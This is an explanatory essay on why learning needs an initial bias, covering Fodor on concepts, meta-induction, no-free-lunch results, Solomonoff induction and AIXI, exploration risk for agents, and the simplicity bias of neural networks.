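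On Aristotle's account, the chain ends in an ability, which need not contain any knowledge of particular facts but does include a bias. Someone who sees a man called Callias forms the general idea of a man. Callias is also a thing seen before a certain date, just as an examined emerald is also grue, but nobody forms that second idea from seeing him. Aristotle says that the soul is "so constituted as to be capable of this process" but does not explain how it came to be that way.

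### Fodor's argument about concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the regress its modern form in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Psychologists often studied concept learning by inventing a word such as "dax", showing people objects and telling them which ones were daxes. Suppose a dax is anything small or red. As Rule and Piantadosi (2025) explain in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Fodor thought people solve such problems by testing hypotheses against the examples. But to test the hypothesis that daxes are the small or red things, they must already be able to think of things as small or red. The examples only show them which of their thoughts goes with the word. Fodor concluded that nobody can learn the simplest concepts in this way, because there are no simpler concepts for stating the hypothesis.

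In 1981, Fodor argued that most concepts with a one-word name are simple in this sense, because attempts to define them had failed. If so, nobody learns the concept of a carburettor. Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have anticipated every future culture, but Rule and Piantadosi note that this does not show where Fodor's reasoning goes wrong.

Fodor later decided that he did not need the claim about simple concepts. *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005), a symposium transcript, contains his revised argument. Learning the concept of a bachelor requires confirming that bachelors are unmarried men, but anyone who can think about unmarried men already has the concept, so there is nothing left to learn. Fodor added that it does not follow that concepts are inborn, because animals can acquire things without learning them in his sense, for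 example by imprinting.

In learning theory terms, Fodor's point is that data cannot enlarge a learner's hypothesis class. Likewise, training a neural network changes its weights but not the range of settings they can take. *Fodor on concepts* (2013), a post on the blog Faculty of Language, calls this part of the argument undeniable. Even the philosopher W. V. Quine, who explained most learning by association, accepted that induction needs some inborn structure to define the possible hypotheses.

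The psychologist Jean Mandler, who spoke after Fodor at the symposium, argued that babies do not start by testing hypotheses, because they don't yet have the concepts to state them. She thought babies redescribe what they see using about 16 inborn notions of space and movement, such as "up", "contact" and "into a container". In her account, a baby's first idea of an animal is something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. Mandler's account has far fewer unlearned concepts than Fodor's, but it still has some.

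Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, accepts that people learn concepts by testing hypotheses, but questions Fodor's assumption that anyone who thinks a thought must already have had the ability to think it. A terrible golfer may hit a hole-in-one by luck, without having the ability to do it. Many cognitive scientists believe that minds generate hypotheses partly at random. A learner could therefore stumble on a hypothesis that it had no ability to think of, find that it fits the data and gain a new concept by keeping it. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but the random process can produce only certain hypotheses, so the hypothesis class is still fixed from the start.

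Rule and Piantadosi doubt that people can gain any expressive power in theory, but argue that they gain a great deal in practice because memory and time are limited. Suppose a learner has ten basic concepts and tries strings of them in order of length. There are a billion strings of nine, so a concept that takes nine basic concepts to spell out is very hard to find. If the learner has already stored the three strings of three that make it up as single units, it has 13 units, and the concept is one of only 2,197 strings of three. The learner could always have expressed the concept, but earlier learning makes it practical to find.

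A full set of concepts is not enough for learning, because a learner that can represent every function cannot predict anything if its prior over those functions is uniform. It also needs to prefer some functions over others, and past problems seem the obvious source of that preference.

### Why past problems cannot supply the first bias

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a learner cannot know what kind of function to expect next from its record of past problems alone. This holds however many problems it has faced, even if someone reveals the whole correct function after each one.

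Let there be N problems, and let each answer be a function that assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs. There are kⁿ such functions, which we can number from 0 to kⁿ − 1. The whole series is then equivalent to a single larger function, which takes the number of a problem and returns the number of its answer. This larger function has N inputs and kⁿ possible outputs, and a learner that has seen the first m answers knows its value at m inputs. We can now reuse the earlier counting result, with N in place of n and kⁿ in place of k:

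series that fit the first m answers: (kⁿ)^(N − m)

series among these in which the next answer is a given function: (kⁿ)^(N − m − 1)

Dividing the second number by the first gives 1/kⁿ for every function, so each of the kⁿ functions is the next answer equally often.

For example, suppose a cook serves oatmeal hot or cold, and each diner may like it hot, cold, both ways or neither way. There are four kinds of diner, so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible series of ten diners. If the first nine like only hot oatmeal, four series remain, one for each kind of tenth diner, so the count gives the cook no reason to serve the tenth diner hot oatmeal. Studying many series to see whether diners tend to be alike would not help, because we could number those series and apply the same proof to them.

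The proof counts every series equally, but critics of Wolpert's average pointed out that nobody has to believe all series are equally likely. Still, the cook who expects the tenth diner to resemble the first nine is adding an assumption to the nine observations. Baxter openly made such an assumption, that all tasks come from one fixed environment.

The same reasoning applies to natural selection in the toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues, where creatures survive by returning the number they receive. If every function starts with an equal share of the population, selection never improves the odds of surviving a new number. After 18 different numbers, the population has shrunk by a factor of about 10²³ and every survivor has a perfect record, but only one in 19 of them will survive the last number.

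An initial bias much smaller than the 1 percent in the earlier example can also change this. If one creature in a million computes f(x) = x at the start, these creatures are the majority after five days. If one in a trillion does, they are the majority after ten. In the unbiased population, about one in 2 × 10²⁴ does at the start, and they become the majority only after all 19 numbers have come up, when there is nothing left to predict.

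### How a bias can start without learning

How a useful bias came to exist is a different question from what justifies trusting it. Confusing the two makes the regress seem more mysterious than it is, because the first has an ordinary causal answer.

No real population starts with every function in equal shares. Ebtekar and colleagues note that molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, perhaps even before life began, so functions that simple circuits can compute turn up more often than others. They cite a 2022 study by Johnston and colleagues, who argued that random mutations produce simple, symmetrical structures far more often than complicated ones because simple structures take less genetic information to specify. Johnston and colleagues found this pattern in protein complexes, RNA shapes and a model gene network. No creature had to learn this bias, because it follows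 from how genes build structures.

Chance can also supply a slight bias. If a useful variant has a probability of one in a billion, a population of several billion will probably contain it. One chance in a billion corresponds to about 30 bits of information, the amount that Raj assumed evolution could find per generation. Raj assumed 400 million bits for a learner as capable as a person. Chance could not supply that many in one step, but selection can accumulate them if each step builds on the last.

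The first bias probably does not count as prior knowledge, even though it improved predictions, which is how we have judged biases so far. A stopped clock that happens to show the right time carries no information about the time, because it would show the same thing at any hour. Similarly, chemistry would have favoured simple functions whether or not they helped anything to survive. Once selection began, the biases that survived did depend on the environment. The chain of learning can therefore start from a bias that is not knowledge and produce knowledge later.

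The first bias may not have fit the world purely by luck. The same physical laws shaped early organisms and the problems they faced, which might explain why a bias towards simplicity suited both.

### Why past success does not justify a bias

Explaining how a bias arose does not show that it will keep working. *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an urn from which someone has drawn three red balls and six white ones. If we assume that every proportion of red balls was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If we assume that the urn started with ten balls of each colour and that drawn balls are not put back, the chance is 7/11, because seven of the remaining 11 balls are red. The same draws therefore make red less likely under the first assumption and more likely under the second.

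Yudkowsky then imagines minds that believe the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep using a rule that always fails, they reply that it has never worked before, which is a good reason by their own rule. People who trust what has worked so far defend their rule in the same way, and neither side could use its record to persuade the other.

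### Justifying one problem at a time

One response is to stop looking for a justification of induction as a whole. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do this, relying on Sober's point that different inferences need different assumptions. A doctor who generalises from a drug trial can cite studies of how bodies process drugs, though those studies rest on further assumptions, for example about their measurements.

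Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this replaces Hume's circle with an endless regress. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling, because it does not rest all inductive reasoning on one enormous, untestable assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this settles the matter, but they agree that the regress is much closer to how justification works in actual research. An engineer with plenty of earlier results may need no further justification. But learning at the start of the chain could not be justified this way, because there were no earlier results.

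### Schurz's meta-induction

Gerhard Schurz proposed a more ambitious solution in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). His method, meta-induction, tracks the past success of each available prediction method and relies on the most successful ones.

Copying the current leader is not safe. Suppose two methods, A and B, always disagree, and the learner copies A whenever they are level. If they alternate in being right, starting with B, the learner is wrong every time, although each method is right half the time. Schurz therefore favours versions that weight several methods by their past success. For probability forecasts, the earlier bound on mixtures then limits regret against the best method on the list, whatever happens.

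This guarantee does not assume that nature is uniform, so it avoids Hume's circle. Schurz then argues that we should use ordinary induction because it has been the most successful method so far, and that the guarantee justifies relying on that record.

In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) accepts the guarantee but denies that it solves Hume's problem. Averaged over all possible sequences of yes and no, meta-induction is right half the time, like every other method. The guarantee compares it only with the methods on its list, so if they all do badly, it can do badly too. As with cross-validation and the bowls of oatmeal, a method can win by a lot in a few worlds and lose by a little in many. In Wolpert's view, such head-to-head comparisons give no reason to prefer a method under conventional Bayesian decision theory. He also thinks the guarantees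 have little bearing on real science, where researchers consider only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them.

Schurz and Wolpert also disagree about priors. Suppose a coin has landed heads ten times. If every sequence of heads and tails was equally likely at the start, the chance of another head is 1/2. If every proportion of heads was equally likely, it is 11/12. Schurz prefers the prior over proportions. Wolpert objects that statistical physics uses the prior over sequences successfully, with the support of thousands of experiments. Those experiments are a good reason to use that prior for magnets, but they are past experience, so they cannot show which prior suits a new kind of problem unless we assume it resembles the old ones.

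Meta-induction is still useful to someone who has a list of methods and does not know which will work. But Schurz's argument does not show that any of them will work or how to choose the list.

### Improving an unjustified start

Yudkowsky trusts simple explanations and past regularities because they have usually worked, and because natural selection would have eliminated brains that were completely unsuited to reasoning. He admits that this argument goes round in a loop, and he does not look for a foundation that needs no defence. But he argues that people can only examine their minds with the minds they have, and that doing so can still reveal faults to correct.

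Aristotle would object that circular reasoning can prove anything. Yudkowsky answers by asking how a belief came to match the world. He imagines a sheet of paper with a statement that everything written on it is true, followed by a figure for the mass of a helium atom. If the figure were right, it would be a coincidence, because nothing connects the paper with helium. Natural selection does connect brains with their surroundings, so he thinks it plausible that brains could get things right.

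This approach cannot convince anyone who starts from very different assumptions. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that "there is no argument that you can explain to a rock", and relies on common sense to tell a reasonable loop from a worthless one. A mind is also not guaranteed to improve by examining itself. The minds that expect the opposite of whatever has happened would review their record of failure and keep their rule, so the method works only for minds whose starting bias is already good enough.

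### How to reword premise 3

Premise 3 holds that a bias that fits the environment comes only from earlier learning. This cannot be true of every such bias, because the first one had no earlier learning to come from. A more accurate version is:

3. A bias that fits an environment closely comes from earlier learning, which began with a weaker bias that nobody had learned.

Here "learning" includes natural selection. The word "closely" allows for the slight biases that chance and chemistry can produce. A close fit could also arise by luck, but for a bias that contains 400 million bits of information, the probability would be 1 in 2 to the power of 400 million. The new wording describes only how biases arise, so someone can accept it and still doubt that we are justified in trusting those biases.

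## Whether a universal learning algorithm escapes the need for assumptions

Schurz's meta-induction can do little better than the best method on its list, so it seems natural to put every possible method on the list. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed something close to this. Solomonoff induction treats every computer program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. Sterkenburg notes that the standard textbook on the subject presents it as a possible solution to the problem of induction. It is probably the best candidate for a general learner that needs no assumptions about its environment.

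### Every program as a hypothesis

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, one bit at a time. This covers most learning problems, since computers store text, pictures and measurements as bits. The method starts with a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and therefore imitate any other computer. The machine reads its program and writes its output one bit at a time, and it cannot erase what it has written.

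Suppose someone chooses the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Any particular 10-bit program then has a probability of 1 in 1,024, and any particular k-bit program has a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. The prior probability of a sequence x, written M(x), is the probability that this random program's output starts with x. Many programs can write x, so M(x) is the sum of their probabilities, and the short ones contribute most. After seeing x, the learner assigns a probability of M(x1) ÷ M(x) to the next bit being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1.

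Suppose a learner has seen 0101010101. On its machine, a program that repeats 01 forever might take 12 bits, and one that writes these ten bits and then only ones might take 22. The repeating program then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the other, so the learner is confident that the next bit is 0. Both programs fit the data, so the confidence comes from the prior. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the example of a sequence of only ones, where the probability of another 1 approaches certainty. A program that writes ones and then switches to zeros has to specify when to switch, which makes it longer than a program that never switches.

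The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that writes it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) contrasts a string of a million ones, which has a very short description, with a record of a million coin tosses, which probably needs about a million bits.

The guarantee for Solomonoff induction follows from the way the coin chooses programs. Take any rival whose predictions a program can compute, and let k be the length of that program. With probability 2⁻ᵏ, the first k tosses spell out the rival's program, so M(x) is at least 2⁻ᵏ times the rival's probability for x, as a theorem in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states. The earlier formula for mixtures then gives

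loss of Solomonoff induction ≤ loss of the rival + k.

If the rival's program is 1,000 bytes long, k is 8,000 bits. Over a million predictions, Solomonoff induction loses at most 0.008 bits per prediction more than this rival. Over 1,000 predictions the bound is uninformative, because a predictor that always gave even odds would lose only 1,000 bits in total. Lattimore and Hutter also point out that the theory limits the total number of errors but not when they happen.

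### A free lunch when worlds have unequal weights

Under the no-free-lunch theorems, every learner has an average error of 1/2 when all possible worlds are weighted equally. Lattimore and Hutter weighted the worlds by Solomonoff's prior instead. In their proof, a learner sees the "yes" or "no" labels of all but a few items in a very large set and has to predict the rest. If three labels are hidden and all the visible ones are "yes", there are eight ways to label the hidden items, all equally likely under equal weights.

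Under Solomonoff's prior, "yes to everything" has a short program however many items there are, so its weight never falls below a fixed level. Each of the other seven labellings needs a program that picks out the exceptions, and its weight shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. The learner should therefore guess "yes" when every visible label is "yes". For any other pattern of visible labels, it can keep its average error at 1/2 or less by always giving whichever answer is more often right. Its average error over all patterns is therefore below 1/2.

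Lattimore and Hutter call this result extremely weak, since the average could be only slightly below 1/2. Unequal weights do not guarantee even that small improvement. Lattimore and Hutter cite a 2001 paper by Schumacher, Vose and Whitley, who found unequal weightings under which every learner still does equally well.

Lattimore and Hutter got a stronger result for a learner that picks the simplest labelling that fits its examples. Suppose someone labels a small random share θ of n items, and the true labelling takes K bits to describe. The learner's error on the remaining items is at most about 2K/(nθ). With a million items, a tenth of them labelled, and a true labelling that takes 500 bits to describe, this is about 1 percent. The full formula also contains constants, which they put at around 100 to 500 bits each and which could roughly double the figure.

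The examples must also cover the problem well. Lattimore and Hutter describe a learner that must label all 16 four-bit strings, where the correct label is the string's first bit. If the learner sees only the labels of the first eight strings, 0000 to 0111, every label is 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong about all eight of the other strings. If coin tosses decide which labels the learner sees, it will very probably find the right rule.

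Solomonoff induction does slightly worse than even odds on most sequences and much better on the few orderly ones. Giving even odds on every bit is a prediction method with a short program, so Solomonoff induction's total log loss exceeds that method's by at most a small constant, even on coin tosses. On an orderly sequence, it can save almost one bit per prediction.

The wins are rare because few sequences are orderly. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 sequences of n bits can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) uses a similar count to argue that generalisation is impossible in most possible universes. Learning can happen only in the few regular ones, and ours appears to be one of them, since dropped bread regularly falls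 to the floor. Lattimore and Hutter add that patternless problems are no more interesting than predicting coin tosses.

Both arguments are reasonable, but neither avoids the circularity Hume identified. Schmidhuber's argument that our universe will probably stay regular assumes the universal prior, so it cannot persuade anyone who doubts that prior.

### A world that programs can generate

Solomonoff induction is guaranteed to learn a sequence only if a program generates it, possibly using random numbers. Sterkenburg treats this restriction as an inductive assumption. It excludes nothing only if every process in nature is computable, a claim he finds hard to evaluate.

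A defender of Solomonoff induction can drop the assumption that the data come from a computable source by claiming less. The regret bound holds for every sequence, computable or not, because it only compares the learner with computable predictors. If no program can predict a sequence, Solomonoff induction will fail on it, but so will any system an engineer could build. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, that it may fail but will succeed if any method can.

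### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. The usual defence is that this hardly matters, because any universal machine can run another's programs given a translator. If the translator takes c bits, changing machines adds at most c bits to the length of any description and to any regret bound. Schmidhuber concludes from this that the choice of machine is unimportant. *Realism about the external world* describes a similar attitude across the field, whose theorems hold for any universal machine.

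But c can be any size, and a learner may need good predictions long before c stops mattering. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) builds on the fact that mixing any computable hypothesis into a universal prior produces another universal prior, because every program keeps some weight. Suppose we give 99.9 percent of the weight to the hypothesis that the sequence is 1,000 zeros followed only by ones, and the remaining 0.1 percent to an ordinary universal prior. If the true sequence is all zeros, then after the first 1,000 the learner will be more than 99.9 percent sure that the next bit is a 1.

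When another 0 arrives, the learner drops the false hypothesis and from then on predicts as the ordinary prior would. By the earlier formula, its total loss is at most about 10 bits higher than the ordinary prior's. The long-run guarantee barely changes, but anyone who relied on the 1,001st prediction got a confident wrong answer. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a universal prior can distribute its probability in any way over sequences of any chosen length.

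One solution would be to find a universal machine that is natural in some sense. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who considered how easily each universal machine can imitate the others. He imagined moving repeatedly from machine to machine, with shorter translators making a move more likely, and hoped that the probability of being at each machine would settle to a stable value. He found that no such stable set of probabilities exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to and from a reference machine, but this requires choosing the reference machine.

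*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) studied a learner with a prior over all universal machines as well as over programs. Like the learner with the bags of marbles, it is uncertain about its own prior. Young proved that the resulting learners are exactly the Solomonoff inductors. A weighted average of universal priors is itself a universal prior, so choosing a set of weights over machines amounts to choosing a single machine. Wolpert's suggestion of averaging over all weightings of worlds ran into a similar difficulty.

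### Putnam's argument

Computing M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually write x. Some programs run for a very long time before they write anything, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether a program will ever do so. The best one can do is run all the programs side by side. Schmidhuber describes a schedule that gives the first program every second step, the second program every second remaining step, and so on. Each time a program writes x, its probability is added to the total. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is.

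Putnam's contrary sequence shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, however well it is designed. Each bit in the sequence is the opposite of what a given program predicts. If the program gives probabilities, each bit is the one with the lower probability, or 0 if both have a probability of 1/2. A second program can write this sequence by running the first, so the sequence is computable. The first program never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step.

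The sequence that defeats a method can be very simple. Someone who starts out thinking every proportion of ones is equally likely should give the next bit a probability of (ones so far + 1) ÷ (bits so far + 2) of being a 1. The sequence that defeats this formula always continues with the less probable bit, or with 0 when the two are equally probable. The probability of a 1 is 1/2 at the start, so the sequence begins with 0. The probability then falls to 1/3, so the next bit is 1. This returns the probability to 1/2, and the pattern continues as 010101 and so on. Most people would spot the pattern after a few bits, but the formula never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2.

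Adding the contrary program to a mixture of predictors does not solve the problem. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the new mixture has its own contrary program and that each addition increases the computing time.

### Why the repair fails

Solomonoff's method avoids Putnam's argument only because it isn't computable. Around 1970, the mathematician Leonid Levin made the method rigorous in a version that seemed to offer a compromise. No program can list exactly the predictors that always give an answer, because no program can determine which ones do. But a program can list all programs, so Levin's version includes those that may stop producing output partway through a sequence.

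The mixture of all members of this larger class is itself a member, which was impossible for the computable predictors. A contrary program also no longer seems to work, because it may wait forever for the answer it is meant to contradict. The mixture is not computable, but a computer can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs side by side.

Sterkenburg explains why this is not enough. A prediction is M(x1) divided by M(x), and this ratio can fall even as the estimates of both numbers rise. He shows that no procedure can approximate the prediction from below, by producing ever larger lower estimates of it. Suppose one could. We could write ones until the procedure showed that the learner gave another 1 a probability above 1/2, which must happen eventually because the learner is certain to pick up an endless run of ones. We then write a 0, write ones until the same thing happens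 again, write another 0, and so on. This sequence is computable, so the learner should come to predict it. But the learner gives a probability below 1/2 to each of infinitely many zeros, which is a contradiction.

To use the method, someone would have to stop approximating at some point and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the method and that program together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument defeats it. If no program can decide, the method cannot be used. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists, though some defenders say that Levin's version comes close. He adds that someone willing to give up computability could use a simpler mixture containing only the predictors that always give an answer.

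### Simplicity relative to what the learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the choice of language and that no computer can run Solomonoff induction. They argue that a learner should favour accessible hypotheses, meaning those that a short program can produce from information the learner already has. For example, writing out *Hamlet* takes a long string of bits, a compressed file is shorter, a command that downloads the play is shorter still, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only its name.

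Formally, they give the universal machine a store, q, that holds everything available to the learner, such as its files and a snapshot of the web. The prior probability of x is now the probability that a random program with access to the store writes an output starting with x. The choice of machine matters less than before, because a learner with access to a more suitable machine has software in its store that imitates that machine. A larger store is not always better, though. In Jorge Luis Borges's imagined library of every possible 410-page book, the directions to any book would be as long as its text.

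Their main theorem limits this learner's regret against any rival program p. Define the information that p adds to q as the number of bits by which the learner's loss on the data would fall if someone put p's code into its store. Then

regret against p ≤ (information p adds to q) − (information q adds to p) + a constant.

The proof compares learners with different stores. A learner with only p in its store can run p, so it loses at most a constant more than p does. The regret against p of a learner with only q is therefore at most a constant more than the gap between the two learners' losses. A learner with both does better than the learner with only q by the information that p adds to q, and better than the learner with only p by the information that q adds to p. The gap is the first improvement minus the second.

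Suppose the data are a record of 1,000 coin tosses. A rival with the record in its code loses nothing, while the learner loses about 1,000 bits, which is the information the rival's code adds. Another rival's code contains a short method and a billion random digits. The original bound would allow a regret of billions of bits, because it depends on the length of the rival's program. The new bound is hardly more than the constant, because the digits carry no information about the tosses.

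Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a program cannot create this kind of information. A rival generated by a program of r bits will on average have at most about r bits of information about the data beyond what is in the store, even if the program uses random numbers. An engineer who wants to beat the learner by 1,000 bits must therefore put about 1,000 bits of extra information about the data into a program, or be extraordinarily lucky.

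The theorem shows that no realistic rival can do much better than this learner. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee accurate predictions. If neither the store nor any short program bears on the data, the learner will do badly, and so will any other learner with the same information. Schurz's guarantee for meta-induction had the same limit. The theory also ignores computing time, so anything the learner could work out from its store counts as available. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that even Plato might have discovered the transformer with unlimited computation.

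The theorem fits premise 2 well. The best learner in this theory uses everything it has stored from earlier learning, and learners with different stores can make very different predictions from the same data. A learner with an empty store has only a preference for programs that are short on its particular machine, which is the kind of weak, unlearned bias the reworded premise 3 allows.

### Whether simplicity does any work

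Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs explains why Solomonoff induction succeeds. The method weights each program by the probability of producing it with fair coin flips, so short programs get more weight. If the coin instead landed on 1 nine times out of ten, a program of 20 ones would have a probability of about 12 percent, while a program of 10 zeros, half as long, would have a probability of one in ten billion. Yet across all suitable universal machines, the biased coin produces the same collection of universal priors as the fair one. Sterkenburg argues that learning is guaranteed because all these priors give every hypothesis enough initial weight for evidence to raise it.

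This objection is strong against anyone who uses Solomonoff induction to prove that simpler theories are more likely to be true. It is weaker against Ebtekar and colleagues, who favour short programs because those are the ones a learner could plausibly have come up with. How quickly a learner succeeds still depends on which hypotheses get the most weight, and the guarantee of eventual success doesn't show how to weight them.

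Solomonoff hoped that his method could serve as a "gold standard" for practical systems to approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction on some machine, so the advice doesn't exclude any computable method. People who claim that modern neural networks approximate universal induction face the same difficulty unless they specify the machine. The philosopher Sven Neth posed a related dilemma in 2023. Defenders answer the objection that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable by pointing to approximations, and the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by pointing to agreement in the long run, but two approximations need not agree even in the long run.

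### From predicting to acting

A learner predicting a sequence always finds out when it was wrong, because its predictions don't change what comes next, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Laurent Orseau showed in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that this difference matters for AIXI, the best-known extension of Solomonoff induction to agents.

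Marcus Hutter proposed an agent called AIXI in 2000. At each step, it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards, and shorter programs again have more weight. AIXI calculates how much reward each possible plan would bring on average over the hypotheses that fit its history, counting later rewards for less, and takes the first action of the best plan. No computer can run AIXI, for the same reason that none can run Solomonoff induction.

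A bad choice of machine does far more damage to an agent that acts than to one that only predicts. Leike and Hutter describe an agent with a "dogmatic" prior. For any rule of behaviour, a universal prior can give 99 percent probability to a world that is normal as long as the agent follows the rule but never gives reward again once the agent breaks it. If the agent expects an average reward of 0.3 from following the rule, it will never break it, because it expects an average of at most about 0.01 from doing so.

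An agent that follows the rule never sees evidence against the threat, because its observations would be the same whether or not the threat were real. The rigged predictor lost 10 bits in recovering from its false belief, but this agent keeps its false belief for as long as the rule gives a tolerable reward. In a game with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it could keep following a rule that is right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing at random.

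The choice of machine also affects how we measure success. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Leike and Hutter proved that, for a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

A Bayesian agent can stop learning too early even if its prior wasn't chosen to mislead it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50 percent chance that it never switches to 1. At the start, there is a 25 percent chance that it already gives 1, so trying it once has an expected value of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. But if the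 agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give 1 falls to about 1 percent. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries again, even if the action starts to give 1 at step 200.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

One remedy is to make the agent explore more. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. If Inq looks only a limited distance ahead, it is guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible from wherever it then is, in every computable environment. An agent that has fallen into a pit with no way out satisfies this guarantee, because no agent could do better from there.

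Cohen and colleagues proved that any agent with this guarantee will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. They assume only that the true environment doesn't offer almost perfect rewards forever. An agent counts as incapacitated if it eventually stops having any recognisable chance to destroy itself. They compare this to a hospital that takes away a patient's pens for safety, which also prevents the patient from doing much of what they could do before.

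The first step of the proof is to show that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has jumped off a high ledge nine times and never jumps again, although it keeps passing the ledge. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives perfect rewards forever after a tenth jump. The agent cannot tell this environment from the real one without jumping. If it never jumps, it fails to act well in that environment, which breaks the guarantee. The same reasoning applies after any number of jumps and to any behaviour a program can describe, so the agent repeats every such behaviour without end.

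If each jump has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, the agent has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500 jumps. If it keeps jumping, its chance of surviving forever is zero, so it can avoid destruction only if it loses the opportunity to jump. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough up. He was too sensible to test it, but it bothered him that he could never find out.

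Much research on reinforcement learning avoids the problem of permanent mistakes by assuming that an agent can always get from any situation to any other. Cohen and colleagues warn that methods built on this assumption may fail catastrophically in the real world, where some mistakes can't be undone.

The theorem applies to any agent that rules out no computable environment in advance. An agent that already knows people cannot fly doesn't need to test this, but it gives up the guarantee in every world where the tenth jump would have worked. Ruling nothing out therefore slows learning and, for an agent that can die, is also dangerous.

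Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that never explores on its own. When it expects to learn something from exploring, it hands control to a mentor, such as a pilot or a surgeon, and watches. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. In a small simulated environment with traps, it did better than both its mentor and the agents that explore for themselves. This works only if the mentor can be trusted to avoid disasters, so the agent relies on what the mentor already knows about danger.

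## Why one kind of neural network succeeds on many tasks

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but engineers have already built the transformer, which looks like a general learner. Researchers designed it to translate text, and much the same network, trained in much the same way, now also works well on images, computer code and proteins, although nobody built any biology into it. If the same design and training method work on such different subjects, perhaps they need no assumptions about any of them. This is mainly an objection to premise 2, that learning from a feasible amount of data requires a bias that fits the environment.

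### Networks that can memorise anything

A network's hypothesis class contains every function that some setting of its weights can compute. If that class were small, the formula from the mushroom problem would explain why networks generalise. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this explanation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 training photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks, and replaced every label with a random one, so that the labels had no relation to the photographs. They then trained several networks on these data without the usual safeguards against memorising.

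| Network | Weights | Random labels matched in training | Accuracy on new photographs after random labels | Accuracy on new photographs after true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

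The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, then did no better than chance on new photographs. Training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger dataset with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a network still matched 95 percent of the random labels.

A network that can match any labels on 50,000 photographs has at least 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ functions in its class. For a class of that size and 50,000 examples, the mushroom formula guarantees only that the error will be below 230 percent, which is useless because error can't exceed 100 percent. The safeguards do not explain the success either, since turning on two of them raised Inception's accuracy only from about 86 to 89 percent.

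The last column of the table points to a better explanation, inductive bias, which is a tendency to learn one function over others that also fit the training data. All four networks are of similar size and can memorise almost anything. Yet after training on the same correctly labelled data, Inception was right about 86 percent of the time on unseen data and the perceptrons about half the time, so they must have learned different functions from among the many that fit the training data.

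### A preference for simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this kind of bias on a problem small enough to study closely. (Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler explanations.) Seven yes-or-no inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions that answer yes or no to each combination. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They wrote each function as a string of 128 bits and measured its complexity by how far a compression method could shorten the string.

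Simple functions came up over and over in the 100 million draws. If every function were equally likely, the draws would almost never have produced the same function twice, and nearly all the functions would have been complex. Each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit, so the two trends cancelled, and the network was about equally likely to produce a function of any level of complexity.

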